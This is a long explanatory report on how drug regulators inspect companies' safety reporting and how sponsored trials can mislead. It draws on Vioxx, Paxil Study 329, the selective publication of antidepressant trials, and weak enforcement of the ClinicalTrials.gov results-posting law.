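European law requires each company that sells medicines to have a qualified person responsible for pharmacovigilance permanently at its disposal. This named individual oversees the company's safety system and answers regulators' questions about it. Peter De Veene had held the post at Roche since June 2011, about seven months before the inspectors arrived. Because one person holds this responsibility, a company cannot tell regulators that safety was another department's job, but the qualified person can only oversee information that reaches the safety department.

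The company must also keep a pharmacovigilance system master file, a requirement that took effect in July 2012, after the first Roche inspection. The file describes who handles safety data, which computer systems and contractors they use, and where the data come from. European guidance asks companies to include their patient support programmes among the sources. An inspector can compare the file with what the company does, and a programme missing from the list counts as a finding.

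Regulators choose most of the companies they inspect by risk, considering how dangerous the products are, how many people use them and how complicated the company's safety system is. These routine inspections follow a schedule. Regulators also make for-cause inspections when they receive information about a problem or when an earlier inspection found a serious one. The law allows inspectors to visit unannounced and to examine the records of firms that the company hires to do its safety work.

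Inspectors cannot read every file, so they usually pick a few medicines and trace their safety data through the whole system. For the second Roche inspection, the European Medicines Agency chose four products, including the cancer drug Avastin. If inspectors find a case in a call centre's notes that is missing from the company's safety database, they look for the cause, which may be a fault that affects every product.

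The inspectors then grade each finding. The MHRA's *Pharmacovigilance Inspection Metrics Report* (2023) gives the definitions and the results for the year from April 2021 to March 2022:

| Grade | Meaning | Findings in 2021/22 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Harms patients' rights, safety or well-being, poses a potential risk to public health, or seriously violates the law or guidelines | 6 |
| Major | Could harm patients or public health, or violates the law or guidelines | 72 |
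| Minor | Would not be expected to harm patients | 91 |

The company can comment on the report before it becomes final, and it proposes how to fix the problems the inspectors found. The regulator may return to check whether the company has made those fixes. In one case from 2021/22, the MHRA reinspected a company that had earlier failed to submit periodic safety reports for two active substances, which the MHRA had graded as a major finding. This time the company had failed to submit them for four, and the MHRA raised the grade to critical.

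### What recent inspections have found

The MHRA carried out 32 inspections of 30 companies in 2021/22, 18 of them routine and 14 for cause. Every inspection produced at least two findings. The for-cause inspections produced four of the six critical findings, so the regulator's information about where to look seems to have been useful. But the other two came from routine inspections, as the Roche findings had, and a regulator that acted only on tip-offs might have missed them.

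In one of those two cases, a company was studying a medicine already on sale, and inspectors visited a site that was treating some of the patients. They compared the patients' medical records with the study's database and found serious adverse events that nobody had entered. The company had sent monitors to the sites only at the beginning and end of the study. It had already submitted its final study report to regulators, and an inspector who read only that report and the database would have seen nothing wrong.

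These numbers don't measure how common such failures are across the industry, because the MHRA deliberately visits companies it considers risky. They are also old, since the newest report on the MHRA's web page *Pharmacovigilance inspection metrics, 2009 to present*, which was last updated in September 2023, covers 2021/22. The MHRA also carries out fewer inspections than it used to. In 2013/14, it made major findings in 56 inspections, more than it carried out in all of 2021/22. It attributes much of the decline to companies' increasingly complex safety systems, which took longer to inspect.

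The European Medicines Agency's *Annual report of the Pharmacovigilance Inspectors' Working Group for 2024* (2025) records 59 inspections of companies that sell medicines with EU-wide licences. National regulators carried out 49 under their own programmes, and one of the agency's committees requested the other ten. Those ten produced 29 major and 58 minor findings but no critical ones. The most common problems were in handling and reporting adverse reactions.

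The public learns little about individual companies from these inspections. The MHRA's statistics do not name the companies it inspected, the EU's inspection schedule is confidential, and the reports on Roche were confidential too. Much of what outsiders know about the Roche inspections became public only because the company sued.

The FDA also inspects drug safety reporting. Its investigators check that a company has written procedures for handling adverse events, as US rules require, and look in its files for reports that it sent late, misclassified or never sent. At the end of the visit they give the company a list of their observations, and the FDA then decides whether the problems call for official action. US rules do not require a master file or a European-style responsible person, so investigators have no standing description of the system to test. The FDA cannot impose a fine tied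 to turnover for late reports, but it can send a warning letter, go to court or, in principle, withdraw a drug's approval.

Inspectors in Europe and the United States mainly check whether safety information reaches the regulator complete and unaltered. Checking whether a company has drawn the right conclusions from its clinical trials is a separate task, and outsiders can do it only by re-analysing the trial data.

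### The 15-day deadline in practice

For drugs in the United States, the 15 days are calendar days, counted from when the company first receives the information. If the company later learns something new about the case, it has another 15 days to send a follow-up. As with devices, outsiders can measure lateness because the FDA's public data include the relevant dates.

*Drug Manufacturers' Delayed Disclosure of Serious and Unexpected Adverse Events to the US Food and Drug Administration* (Ma, Marinovic and Karaca-Mandic, JAMA Internal Medicine, 2015) examined about 1.6 million reports that were subject to the deadline and that the FDA received between January 2004 and June 2014. About 160,000 (10%) were late, and some 40,000 of those concerned a patient who had died. Manufacturers were more likely to be late in reporting a death than another serious event.

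These patients had already died when the reports fell due, so the delays endanger other people, who go on taking the drug while the FDA waits. Ma and colleagues suggested that companies may spend longer verifying a death, but noted that the rules allow no extra time for this. Companies may also delay deliberately, because a death is the most damaging thing they can report. As with devices, the dates do not show which explanation is right, although device makers were late less often with deaths.

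### Reactions that nobody reports

Ma and colleagues could study only the reports that arrived. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006), a review of 37 studies from 12 countries, gives the standard estimate of how many reactions go unreported. Each study estimated how many reactions had occurred, for example by monitoring patients closely, and compared the result with the number of reports. In the median study, 94% of reactions had gone unreported. Serious reactions were reported somewhat more often, but in studies of a specific serious reaction to a specific drug, the median share unreported was still 85%.

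The 94% mainly measures underreporting by doctors and patients, though people sometimes cite it as evidence that drug companies hide harm. Doctors and patients may not connect a symptom with a drug, may be too busy to report it or may assume that regulators already know. Suppose a drug causes 1,000 reactions and people report 60 of them, all to the manufacturer. A company that forwarded every report would send the regulator 60, and one that lost half would send 30. A good inspection could recover the 30 missing reports, but not the 940 reactions that nobody reported to the company.

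### Checking without the manufacturer

To find unreported harms, a regulator needs records kept for other purposes. In 2007 Congress ordered the FDA to set up an active surveillance system with access to data on at least 100 million people by July 2012. The FDA began a pilot called Mini-Sentinel in 2009 and launched the full Sentinel System in 2016.

Sentinel gets its data from insurers and healthcare organisations, which keep their own patients' records but arrange them in a common format. Drug manufacturers supply none of it. When the FDA has a question about a drug, it sends each organisation the same program to run on its records. The organisations return mostly summary results, so the FDA does not need a central store of medical histories. The program can count how many people started the drug and how many later went to hospital with a particular diagnosis, and compare them with similar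 people on another treatment.

After the blood thinner dabigatran went on sale in 2010, the FDA received far more reports of serious bleeding for it than for warfarin, the older drug it was meant to replace. Doctors had known for decades that warfarin causes bleeding and had little reason to report another case. *Dabigatran and Postmarketing Reports of Bleeding* (Southworth, Reichman and Unger, 2013), written by three FDA officials, describes how the agency used Mini-Sentinel to compare new users of both drugs. Bleeding in the gut or the brain was no more common on dabigatran and appeared to be less common, so the large number of reports had reflected the drug's novelty.

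However, that analysis did not fully adjust for differences between the two groups of patients. The FDA later studied more than 134,000 older patients in Medicare, the US public insurance programme, and matched the groups more carefully. Dabigatran users had fewer strokes and less bleeding in the brain than warfarin users, but more bleeding in the gut. With independent data, the FDA did not have to rely on reports, but its first answer still depended on how its analysts compared the two groups.

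Sentinel also has limits. Insurance claims exist to get bills paid, so they capture a hospital stay for internal bleeding much better than a rash, low mood or dizzy spell that the patient never mentions to a doctor. They usually omit medicines bought without a prescription and may miss deaths outside hospital. Patients change insurers, which makes it hard to follow them for the years a cancer might take to develop. Most Sentinel studies start with a specific question, which often comes from the reports that doctors, patients and manufacturers send in.

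## How company sponsorship tilts trial results: Vioxx, Paxil and the antidepressants

Drug companies pay for many of the trials of their own products, and these trials favour the product more often than independent trials do. Researchers call this sponsorship bias. The company decides what to compare its drug with, which outcomes to measure, when to stop counting them, how to label harms and which trials to publish, and each decision can make the drug look better. The bias rarely involves invented data, so an inspector who checked the published numbers against the patients' records might find them all correct.

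### How an accurate report can mislead

A company testing a new painkiller against an old one can give the old drug at a dose too low to work well. If it measures pain in ten ways, it can publish only the three on which its drug did best. It can stop counting side effects a month before it stops counting benefits, or divide cases of fainting among "dizziness", "fatigue" and "falls" so that no single figure looks alarming. If the trial still goes badly, the company can leave it unpublished and run another.

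*Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (Medical Xpress, 2017) gives a similar list from researchers who reviewed the evidence. They add that a sponsor can "spin" the conclusions by describing a weak result in strong words. AI labs have comparable freedom when they estimate how much AI speeds up their research, but the evidence from medicine is older and much larger.

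University researchers usually co-author company trials, which may suggest that someone independent has checked the data. *Sponsors' participation in conduct and reporting of industry trials* (Lundh, Krogsbøll and Gøtzsche, 2012) examined 69 company-sponsored trials published in The Lancet in 2008 and 2009. It found only one in which academic authors had entered the data without the sponsor or a contractor taking part.

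### Vioxx and the missing heart attacks

Merck's painkiller Vioxx (rofecoxib) went on sale in the United States in May 1999. Older anti-inflammatory drugs can cause fatal stomach bleeding, and Merck wanted to show that Vioxx was safer. In its VIGOR trial, 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis took either Vioxx or naproxen, one of these older drugs. The New England Journal of Medicine (NEJM) published the results in November 2000. Vioxx roughly halved the rate of serious stomach and bowel problems compared with naproxen, and FDA reviewers agreed that this benefit was real.

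Patients on Vioxx also had more heart attacks, but a reader could easily have missed how many more. Berman (2021), in *How Vioxx Exposed Conflicts of Interest at the Food and Drug Administration*, points out that the trial's authors reversed the comparison between the two results. They gave the risk of stomach problems on Vioxx relative to naproxen, which was about 0.5, but the risk of heart attacks on naproxen relative to Vioxx, which was 0.2. Both numbers look reassuring, but the second means that heart attacks were four or five times as common on Vioxx.

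VIGOR compared Vioxx with naproxen and had no placebo group, so it could not show whether Vioxx caused heart attacks or naproxen prevented them. The VIGOR paper suggested that naproxen had protected patients. Shari Targum, an FDA medical officer, noted that no placebo-controlled trial of naproxen supported this theory. Merck had an ethical argument for the design, since a placebo would have left people with arthritis in pain. Not every design choice favoured Merck. The trial gave Vioxx at twice the dose approved for osteoarthritis, which probably made any harm easier to detect.

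Merck also stopped counting heart attacks before it stopped counting stomach problems. Three patients on Vioxx had heart attacks between the two dates, and the article left them out. NEJM's editors, Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen (2005), in *Expression of Concern*, published the counts with and without them:

| Patients | Three cases included? | Heart attacks on Vioxx | Heart attacks on naproxen | Relative risk on Vioxx (95% confidence interval) |
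|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | No | 17 | 4 | 4.25 (1.39 to 17.37) |
| All | Yes | 20 | 4 | 5.00 (1.68 to 20.13) |
| No medical need for aspirin | No | 9 | 4 | 2.25 (0.63 to 10.02) |
| No medical need for aspirin | Yes | 12 | 4 | 3.00 (0.91 to 12.78) |

The three cases make little difference to the trial as a whole, but they matter more to the article's account of who was at risk. A small group of patients should have been taking low-dose aspirin to protect their hearts, which the trial did not allow. This group accounted for only 4% of the time patients spent on Vioxx, yet had eight of the heart attacks. The article reported a difference between these patients and everyone else, which suggested that doctors could avoid most of the danger by identifying people who needed aspirin.

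All three missing heart attacks were among the patients with no need for aspirin. Curfman and colleagues called the article's conclusion about the two groups misleading. The full data do not prove that Vioxx endangered people with no need for aspirin, because the confidence interval still includes 1, which would mean no difference in risk. But adding the three missing cases changes the count from 9 heart attacks against 4 to 12 against 4, which is a much worse basis for reassuring these patients.

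### The dispute over the cut-off date

The editors had known about the three heart attacks since 2001, when the FDA published updated data. They had assumed the heart attacks happened too late for the authors to include. In November 2005 they saw a Merck memo, dated 5 July 2000, that had emerged in a lawsuit. It showed that at least two of the authors had known about the heart attacks four and a half months before publication. The authors had revised the article twice in that time. In December the editors published their expression of concern, a formal warning about an article's reliability, and asked for a correction.

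The authors refused. Almost a dozen who did not work for Merck replied, "We stand by our original article", according to Fox News' *Authors stand by Vioxx study*. Merck (2006) also defended the article and said, correctly, that it had promptly told the FDA about the later heart attacks. A timeline in CMAJ, the Canadian Medical Association's journal, shows that Merck sent the FDA data including the three cases in August 2000, before the article appeared.

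Thomas Schnitzer, one of the outside authors, gave the fullest defence in Pharmaceutical Executive's *Thought Leader* (2006). He argued that researchers must decide before they see the results when to stop counting, and must not change the rule afterwards. He also said that a fourfold and a fivefold risk are essentially the same. Both points are reasonable. A company that could extend or shorten a trial after seeing the results could stop when it suited the company best.

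But even when cut-off dates are fixed in advance, a trial that counts benefits for longer than harms will make the balance between them look better than it was. Schnitzer said that the trial's independent safety board had set the cut-off for heart problems, about two weeks before the one for benefits. When the editors reaffirmed their concern in March 2006, they said that Merck had chosen the date shortly before the trial ended, and that the gap was a month. Their own tables fit a month better, since they show 383 more patient-years of treatment with Vioxx at the later date, or roughly five weeks for each of about 4,000 people.

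Schnitzer also said that the outside authors learned of the three heart attacks only six months after publication. This clears them of hiding the cases, but it means they put their names to an article without knowing all the relevant data. Another dispute concerned data on heart problems that somebody deleted from the manuscript two days before Merck submitted it. The editors found traces of the deletion on a computer disk. Schnitzer said the deleted material was an empty table.

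NEJM also had a financial interest in the article. Berman, who thinks the journal should never have published the trial in that form, reports that it sold 929,000 reprints, mostly to Merck, for between $697,000 and $836,000. James Wright, who was working as an expert witness for law firms in the Vioxx litigation, told CMAJ that NEJM should have acted in February 2001, when the FDA made all 20 heart attacks public.

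Merck therefore reported more fully to the FDA than to doctors, but the FDA still did not settle the question. Its advisers discussed the heart attacks in February 2001 but, by Berman's account, did not press for another study. Vioxx stayed on sale until September 2004, when the placebo-controlled APPROVe trial showed that it doubled the risk of heart attack and stroke. By then, according to *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*, more than 80 million people had used it.

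The published report of the APPROVe trial stated that the extra risk became apparent after 18 months, which implied that shorter courses might be safe. NEJM later corrected the report because it had misdescribed the statistical test behind this claim. NEJM Clinician (2006) quotes the journal's statistical consultant, who found that the data did not show that shorter courses were safe.

A cut-off can exaggerate benefits as well as conceal harms. *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* describes two trials of celecoxib, a rival to Vioxx. The published reports of these trials gave misleading results from the first six months. In those results, celecoxib caused fewer ulcers than competing drugs.

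### Study 329 and the changing outcomes

SmithKline Beecham, now part of GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), tested its antidepressant Paxil (paroxetine) on adolescents in the 1990s in a trial called Study 329. For eight weeks, 275 people aged 12 to 18 with major depression took Paxil, the older antidepressant imipramine, or a placebo. A 2001 article in a psychiatric journal, with Martin Keller of Brown University as first author, reported the results and concluded that Paxil was "generally well tolerated and effective" (quoted in Retraction Watch's *Re-analysis of controversial Paxil study shows drug “ineffective and unsafe” for teens*, 2015).

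Before the trial began, the company wrote a protocol, a plan specifying the trial's methods and the outcomes to measure. It named two main outcomes. One was the average fall in patients' scores on the Hamilton scale, a standard measure of depression. The other was the share of patients who responded, meaning their score fell by at least half or reached 8 or lower. The protocol also listed six secondary outcomes.

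Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues (2015), in *Restoring Study 329*, went back to this protocol and re-analysed the trial in The BMJ. They found no statistically significant difference between the three groups on any outcome it named:

| Main outcome after eight weeks | Paxil | Imipramine | Placebo | P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average fall in depression score | 10.7 | 9.0 | 9.1 | 0.20 |
| Patients who responded | 66.7% | 58.5% | 55.2% | 0.27 |

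The P value is the probability of differences at least this large if the treatments all worked equally well. Researchers usually require it to be below 0.05. Scores for Paxil and placebo also differed by only 1.6 points, less than the 4 points the protocol had set as the smallest difference that would matter to patients. Depression improved greatly in all three groups, so a doctor treating one adolescent with Paxil could easily have believed the drug was working.

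The published article reached a different conclusion by using different outcomes. It reported statistically significant results on four measures, none of which appeared in the protocol. The company's internal report had covered 28 measures. If a drug does nothing and researchers test it on 28 unrelated measures, the chance that at least one will have a P value below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95²⁸, or about 76%. The real chance was lower, because measures of depression tend to rise and fall together, but adding measures still made Paxil more likely to appear effective by luck.

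The company reported that the four measures came from an analysis plan written about two months before anyone learned which patients had taken which drug. If so, nobody could have chosen them by looking at the results. Le Noury and colleagues repeatedly asked GSK for the plan but never received it. They also found that the company had skipped a step in its protocol, which required it to test for any difference among the three groups before comparing two of them.

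The re-analysts' efficacy calculations matched those in the company's own report, and the FDA had reached a similar view long before. According to *No correction, no retraction, no apology, no comment* (Doshi, 2015), an FDA reviewer wrote in 2002 that Study 329 "should be considered as a failed trial". That year, American doctors wrote more than two million Paxil prescriptions for children and adolescents, although the FDA had not approved the drug for them. The company's marketing had described the trial as showing "REMARKABLE Efficacy and Safety".

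### Suicidal behaviour under another name

The harms in Study 329 were much harder to check than the benefits, because the way the company classified them affected every later count. When a patient thought about suicide or attempted it, the company's coding system usually recorded "emotional lability", a term that most readers would take to mean moodiness. Le Noury and colleagues returned to the words that the trial's doctors had originally used. They coded these with a standard medical dictionary, without knowing which drug each patient had taken. The number of patients with suicidal or self-injurious behaviour rose:

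| Source of the count | Paxil (93 patients) | Imipramine (95 patients) | Placebo (87 patients) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published article | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Company's internal report | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| 2015 re-analysis | 11 | 4 | 2 |

Part of the increase came from the weeks when patients were coming off the drug, which the re-analysts included but the company had apparently assigned to a later phase of the study. The re-analysts also counted one possible case in each of the imipramine and placebo groups.

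The article grouped harms in a way that made Paxil look closer to placebo. It combined psychiatric problems with headaches and dizziness under "nervous system", and reported 115 events on Paxil and 65 on placebo. Headaches and dizziness are common whatever people take, and they accounted for 54 of the Paxil events and 50 of the placebo events. Removing them leaves 61 events on Paxil and 15 on placebo, which raises the ratio from less than two to one to about four to one.

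The article also left out any harm that affected fewer than 5% of patients. A company can keep a more common harm out of such a table, even unintentionally, by recording it under several names. For example, if 10% of patients become agitated and staff record some as "agitated", some as "anxious" and some as "nervous", each label may fall below 5%.

The article also discounted some harms because of doctors' opinions about their cause. Eleven patients on Paxil had serious adverse events, compared with two on placebo. According to the article, the treating doctors attributed only one of the eleven cases to Paxil. In a randomised trial, nobody needs to judge the cause of each case, because the placebo group shows how many such events would have happened without the drug.

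Some harms were missing even from GSK's internal report. To find them, Le Noury and colleagues needed the case report forms, on which doctors had recorded each patient's visits. GSK supplied about 77,000 pages, but only through a remote system that showed one page at a time and did not allow printing. The team spent about a thousand hours on the forms of 93 patients, a third of the total, and found that at least a thousand pages were missing. In the forms they read for 31 Paxil patients, they found 159 adverse events, 23 more than GSK had listed.

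The reanalysis team's own choices are also open to question. The team mostly read the forms of patients who had dropped out or become suicidal, so the share of missing events may have been lower among the other patients. They did not run statistical tests on harms, and they acknowledged that other researchers might code several of the suicidal cases differently. One member had testified against GSK in lawsuits over Paxil, and a law firm had paid another for advice on Study 329. But unlike the original authors, they published their coding and data so that others could repeat the work.

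Keller stood by the original conclusions, according to The Brown Daily Herald's *Reanalysis of Paxil study sparks new round of criticism* (2015). GSK maintained that the article reflected the honest views of the researchers who signed it. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, however, describes documents from a legal case indicating that a writer at a medical communications company produced every draft, with limited input from the named authors. The authors deny that the article was ghostwritten.

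In 2012 GSK agreed to pay $3 billion to settle criminal and civil charges, including charges that it had promoted Paxil for adolescents and helped prepare a misleading article about Study 329. Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025) reports that the journal issued an expression of concern about the article on 30 September 2025, three weeks after a lawyer sued to force a retraction. Until then the article had carried no warning. A judge dismissed the lawsuit in 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’*.

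Researchers studying which antidepressants work for adolescents still have to decide how to treat old trials like this one. Gong, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative efficacy of antidepressants for acute adolescent major depressive disorder*, set out to measure how much trials with serious data problems affect current estimates.

### Which antidepressant trials reached the journals

Vioxx and Paxil became famous because their reporting was unusually bad, so they cannot show how common such problems are. A better test compares what the regulator received with what doctors could read, for every trial of one type of drug. Turner, Matthews and colleagues did this in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008). A company must tell the FDA about all the trials it intends to use to support a drug, including those that fail, so the agency's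 files gave them a nearly complete list.

Researchers identified 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients, and searched the medical journals for each one. The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, meaning that the drug clearly outperformed placebo. *Effectiveness of antidepressants* notes that all but one of these appeared in a journal. Of the 36 trials that the FDA considered negative or questionable, 22 never appeared, 11 appeared in articles that presented them as positive, and only three appeared in articles that agreed with the FDA's judgment.

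Of the 51 trials in published articles, 48 (94%) were apparently successful, compared with 51% of the trials in the FDA's files. The drugs did work better than placebo, but less well than the journals suggested. The average effect was 0.41 standard deviations in the published articles and 0.31 in the FDA's data. According to *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials*, using the FDA's data reduced the apparent benefit of every drug, by between 10% and 41%.

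The comparison does not show whether companies withheld the missing trials or journals rejected them as uninteresting. The changed conclusions of the 11 trials are harder to blame on journals, because someone had to write the articles that presented those trials as successes.

Reporting has since improved, though not completely. In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the analysis for four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. All 15 positive trials appeared in journals with the same conclusion that the FDA had reached, as did 7 of the 15 negative ones. The share of unsuccessful trials reported accurately in journals had therefore risen from 8% (3 of 36) in the earlier analysis to 47%. The published results overstated the average effect by 0.05 standard deviations, down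 from 0.10.

These numbers are small, come from one class of drug, and cover benefits but not harms. The improvement came while public registries were making trials harder to hide, but the comparison cannot show how much of it the registries caused.

### Sponsored and independent trials compared

Turner and colleagues had no independent trials to compare with the companies' trials. The largest attempt at that comparison is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, which Andreas Lundh and four co-authors published in 2017 for Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. The review combined 75 earlier papers on the subject, covering more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

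| What the reviewers compared | Risk ratio, sponsored to other studies (95% confidence interval) | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Results on benefits favoured the product | 1.27 (1.17 to 1.37) | 25 |
| Results on harms favoured the product | 1.37 (0.64 to 2.93) | 4 |
| Overall conclusions favoured the product | 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51) | 29 |
| Conclusions agreed with the study's own results | 0.83 (0.70 to 0.98) | 6 |
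| Study had satisfactory blinding | 1.25 (1.05 to 1.50) | 13 |

A risk ratio of 1.27 means that sponsored studies had favourable results 27% more often than independent ones. If 50 in every 100 independent studies favoured a product, about 64 in every 100 sponsored ones would. The reviewers rated this evidence as moderate quality and the evidence on conclusions as low quality. They had so little evidence on harms that sponsorship might have made those results look much better or somewhat worse. This gap is unfortunate because coding did so much to obscure the harms in Study 329.

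More recent trials show a similar pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* includes 409 trials with company funding. The results favoured the sponsor in 92.1% of the trials funded only by companies, and in 80.1% of those that also had other funding. Both percentages would probably be lower for less-cited trials, because researchers tend to cite successes. But this tendency should affect both groups, so it does not easily explain the difference between them.

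In this sample, trials with a public full protocol were no less likely to favour the sponsor. Results were favourable in 89.7% of them and 84.0% of the others, a difference small enough to be chance. A protocol is useful only if somebody compares it with the article, as Le Noury and colleagues did.

### Better trials or likelier winners

Companies have money, experience and regulators to satisfy, so sponsored trials might produce more favourable results because they are better run. The Cochrane reviewers found some support for this. Sponsored studies more often had satisfactory blinding, meaning that patients and researchers did not know who was taking which treatment, but the reviewers found no difference on most other standard measures of quality. However, better blinding should make favourable results rarer, because people who know they are taking a promising new drug tend to report feeling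 better.

Trial size is a more plausible explanation for the gap between sponsored and independent trials. Large trials are more likely to detect a modest benefit, and companies can afford them. If both kinds of trial found equally large effects but sponsored trials reached statistical significance more often, the gap would reflect resources rather than bias. The Cochrane reviewers found 19 papers that compared effect sizes, but the papers differed too much to combine, so trial size could still explain part of the gap.

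Sponsored trials may also have more favourable results because companies test drugs that are more likely to work. A company has usually studied a drug in animals and small groups of patients before it pays for a large trial, and it will abandon drugs that look weak. A public body may fund a trial because doctors doubt that a treatment works. Comparing sponsored trials with independent ones cannot rule out that the results differ only because companies choose more promising drugs.

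Comparing two accounts of the same trial can separate the effect of reporting from a company's skill at choosing drugs. That skill cannot explain why 11 antidepressant trials that the FDA considered unsuccessful were presented as successes in journals, or why sponsored studies' conclusions agreed less often with their own results. At least some of the advantage therefore comes from how companies analyse and report trials, but nobody knows how much of the 27% this accounts for.

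Trials without company funding can also produce biased results. The US National Institute of Mental Health funded a well-known trial of the antidepressant fluoxetine in adolescents. Mad in America, a website critical of mainstream psychiatry, reports that a 2025 re-analysis found 11 suicide-related adverse events among patients taking fluoxetine that the original researchers had not reported. Researchers may want a treatment to succeed because they have spent years on it.

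## Compulsory posting of trial results and the outside re-analysis of Medtronic's data

A 2007 US law requires sponsors to post the results of many trials in a public registry, whatever they show, to prevent selective publication. Many sponsors have ignored the law, and by mid-2026 the FDA had never fined anyone for breaking it. In 2011 the device maker Medtronic went further than the law required for one product, giving its trial data to Yale University, which hired two outside teams to analyse them. The teams learned far more about the product than they could have from any registry entry, but they never saw a company study of 3,647 patients that Medtronic had lost in its own archives.

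### Who must post results, and by when

The FDA Amendments Act of 2007 requires trial sponsors to post results on ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's registry of trials. A sponsor is the organisation or person who starts a trial and has authority over it, often a university or hospital rather than a company. The law covers trials that give people a drug, device or other treatment that the FDA regulates. It exempts Phase 1 trials, which are usually small first tests of safety and dose, and small feasibility studies of devices.

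The results are due one year after the "primary completion date", when the last patient makes the last visit needed to measure the trial's main outcome. If a trial measures back pain six months after surgery and the last patient's six-month visit is on 10 March 2025, the sponsor must post the results by 10 March 2026, even if it keeps following the patients for years. The sponsor can get a certificate of delay if the FDA has not yet approved the product or the use that the trial tested.

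The sponsor fills in tables showing how many people took part, the results for each outcome and which harms occurred. It must list every type of serious adverse event, but it can leave out other types that affected no more than 5% of the patients in any group. The article on the Paxil trial in adolescents had a similar threshold, and the same weakness remains: a harm split among several labels can be left out because too few patients fall under each one.

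For ten years, nobody could say exactly which trials the law covered. Two early studies, published in 2012 and 2015, found very low compliance but included some trials that did not have to report. The government settled the question with a detailed rule, published in late 2016 and in force since 2017. The rule defines the covered trials using specific fields in the registry, so a computer can identify most of them. It also allows the FDA to fine a sponsor more than $10,000 a day for each late trial, which could add up to over $3.6 million for a trial posted a year late.

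### How many sponsors complied

The first trials under the new rule became due in January 2018. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked all of them that they could identify. They wrote software that downloaded the entire registry, picked out the trials that met the rule's criteria and compared each trial's completion date with the date its results arrived. On 16 September 2019 the registry held 316,342 trials. The researchers set aside 666 that were due but had certificates of delay, and left out any whose status was unclear. That left 4,209 whose results were due:

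| Results by September 2019 | Trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted within a year, as the law requires | 1,722 | 40.9% |
| Submitted late | 964 | 22.9% |
| Not submitted | 1,523 | 36.2% |

Half of all trials had results within 424 days, only 59 days over the limit. But the share of trials that complied stopped rising in July 2018.

Companies complied more often than universities and hospitals. After adjusting for other differences between the trials, DeVito and colleagues found that the odds of posting on time were about three times as high for companies as for sponsors outside industry and government. The US government had the worst record, posting results on time for 31.4% of its own trials. Experience mattered more than the type of sponsor. The odds of posting on time were almost 12 times as high for sponsors with the most registered trials as for those with the fewest. Much of the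 lateness may therefore come from a lack of staff and routine rather than a wish to hide bad results. However, overdue trials were more likely to stay unreported if a company had sponsored them. Some companies may have been reluctant to post those results, but the registry does not record sponsors' reasons.

Missing and invalid dates hamper the study of late device reports, but the law on posting trial results deals with this problem well. A trial sponsor is legally responsible for the accuracy of its registry entry, so if the entry makes a trial look overdue, the sponsor is in breach even if the real completion date was later.

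DeVito and colleagues checked whether trials had posted results but did not assess the quality of those results. Earlier research had found that results in the registry were generally good and in many ways more complete than journal articles. Some of the 1,523 trials without posted results may have been published in journals, so that figure may overstate how many trials had hidden results.

### Eight notices and no fines

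The FDA begins enforcement with a private warning called a pre-notice. If the sponsor does not comply, the agency can issue a public Notice of Noncompliance, which gives the sponsor 30 days to comply before it risks a fine. The first such notice went to Acceleron Pharma in April 2021, more than three years after the first deadlines under the new rule. FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov - Notices of Noncompliance and Civil Money Penalty Actions* listed eight notices by July 2026, two of them to individual doctors, and no fines.

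Warnings are rare too. FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t* reports that the FDA sent 232 pre-notices between 2013 and April 2026. DeVito and colleagues found that 2,487 trials had broken the law as of one date in 2019.

Universities Allied for Essential Medicines, a campaign group, petitioned the FDA to send at least 250 pre-notices a year, to issue formal notices more readily and to fine sponsors who still refused to comply. The agency replied in FDA (2024). According to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*, the FDA began publishing its pre-notices but refused to commit to fines, saying that enforcement was at its discretion.

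In 2026 the FDA tried a gentler method on a much larger scale. On 30 March it sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about over 3,000 trials that appeared to lack results, according to Foley & Lardner's *Clinical Trial Transparency Enforcement*. The agency called the messages a request for voluntary compliance. Columbia Gorge News reported in April that none of the FDA's earlier notices had led to a civil penalty.

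The FDA's analysis found no results for 29.6% of the trials that were highly likely to be required to post them. This is lower than the 36.2% that DeVito and colleagues found in 2019, but the difference may not reflect an improvement. The FDA selected its trials differently and, according to King & Spalding's *FDA reminds sponsors and researchers to disclose clinical trial results to ClinicalTrials.gov*, did not disclose the period it examined. It also did not give separate figures for drugs and devices.

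When it announced the reminders, the FDA said that companies and researchers often fail to disclose negative results. The antidepressant trials described earlier support this, because the FDA had files on the ones that were never published in a journal. The 29.6% figure doesn't add to that evidence, because it doesn't show how the missing trials turned out.

### Naming the late sponsors

DeVito and colleagues also run a website, the FDAAA TrialsTracker, which uses their software to list overdue trials and rank sponsors by compliance. It needs no help from sponsors or the FDA. Anyone can inspect the code, and sponsors can get their trials off the overdue list by posting the results. *Compliance with requirement to report results on the EU Clinical Trials Register* (Goldacre, DeVito and colleagues, 2018) introduced a similar tool for Europe, where sponsors must also post results within a year.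 There, too, companies and sponsors with many trials complied better than others.

It is uncertain whether naming sponsors makes them post sooner. The American tracker started in early 2018, and on-time reporting was flat from that July until at least September 2019. Compliance might have been worse without the tracker, but it covered every sponsor at once, so there was no unnamed group to compare. DeVito and colleagues say only that public audit "may help" until regulators enforce the law. The tracker is also a limited audit, because it shows whether a sponsor has posted results but not whether they match the trial's records.

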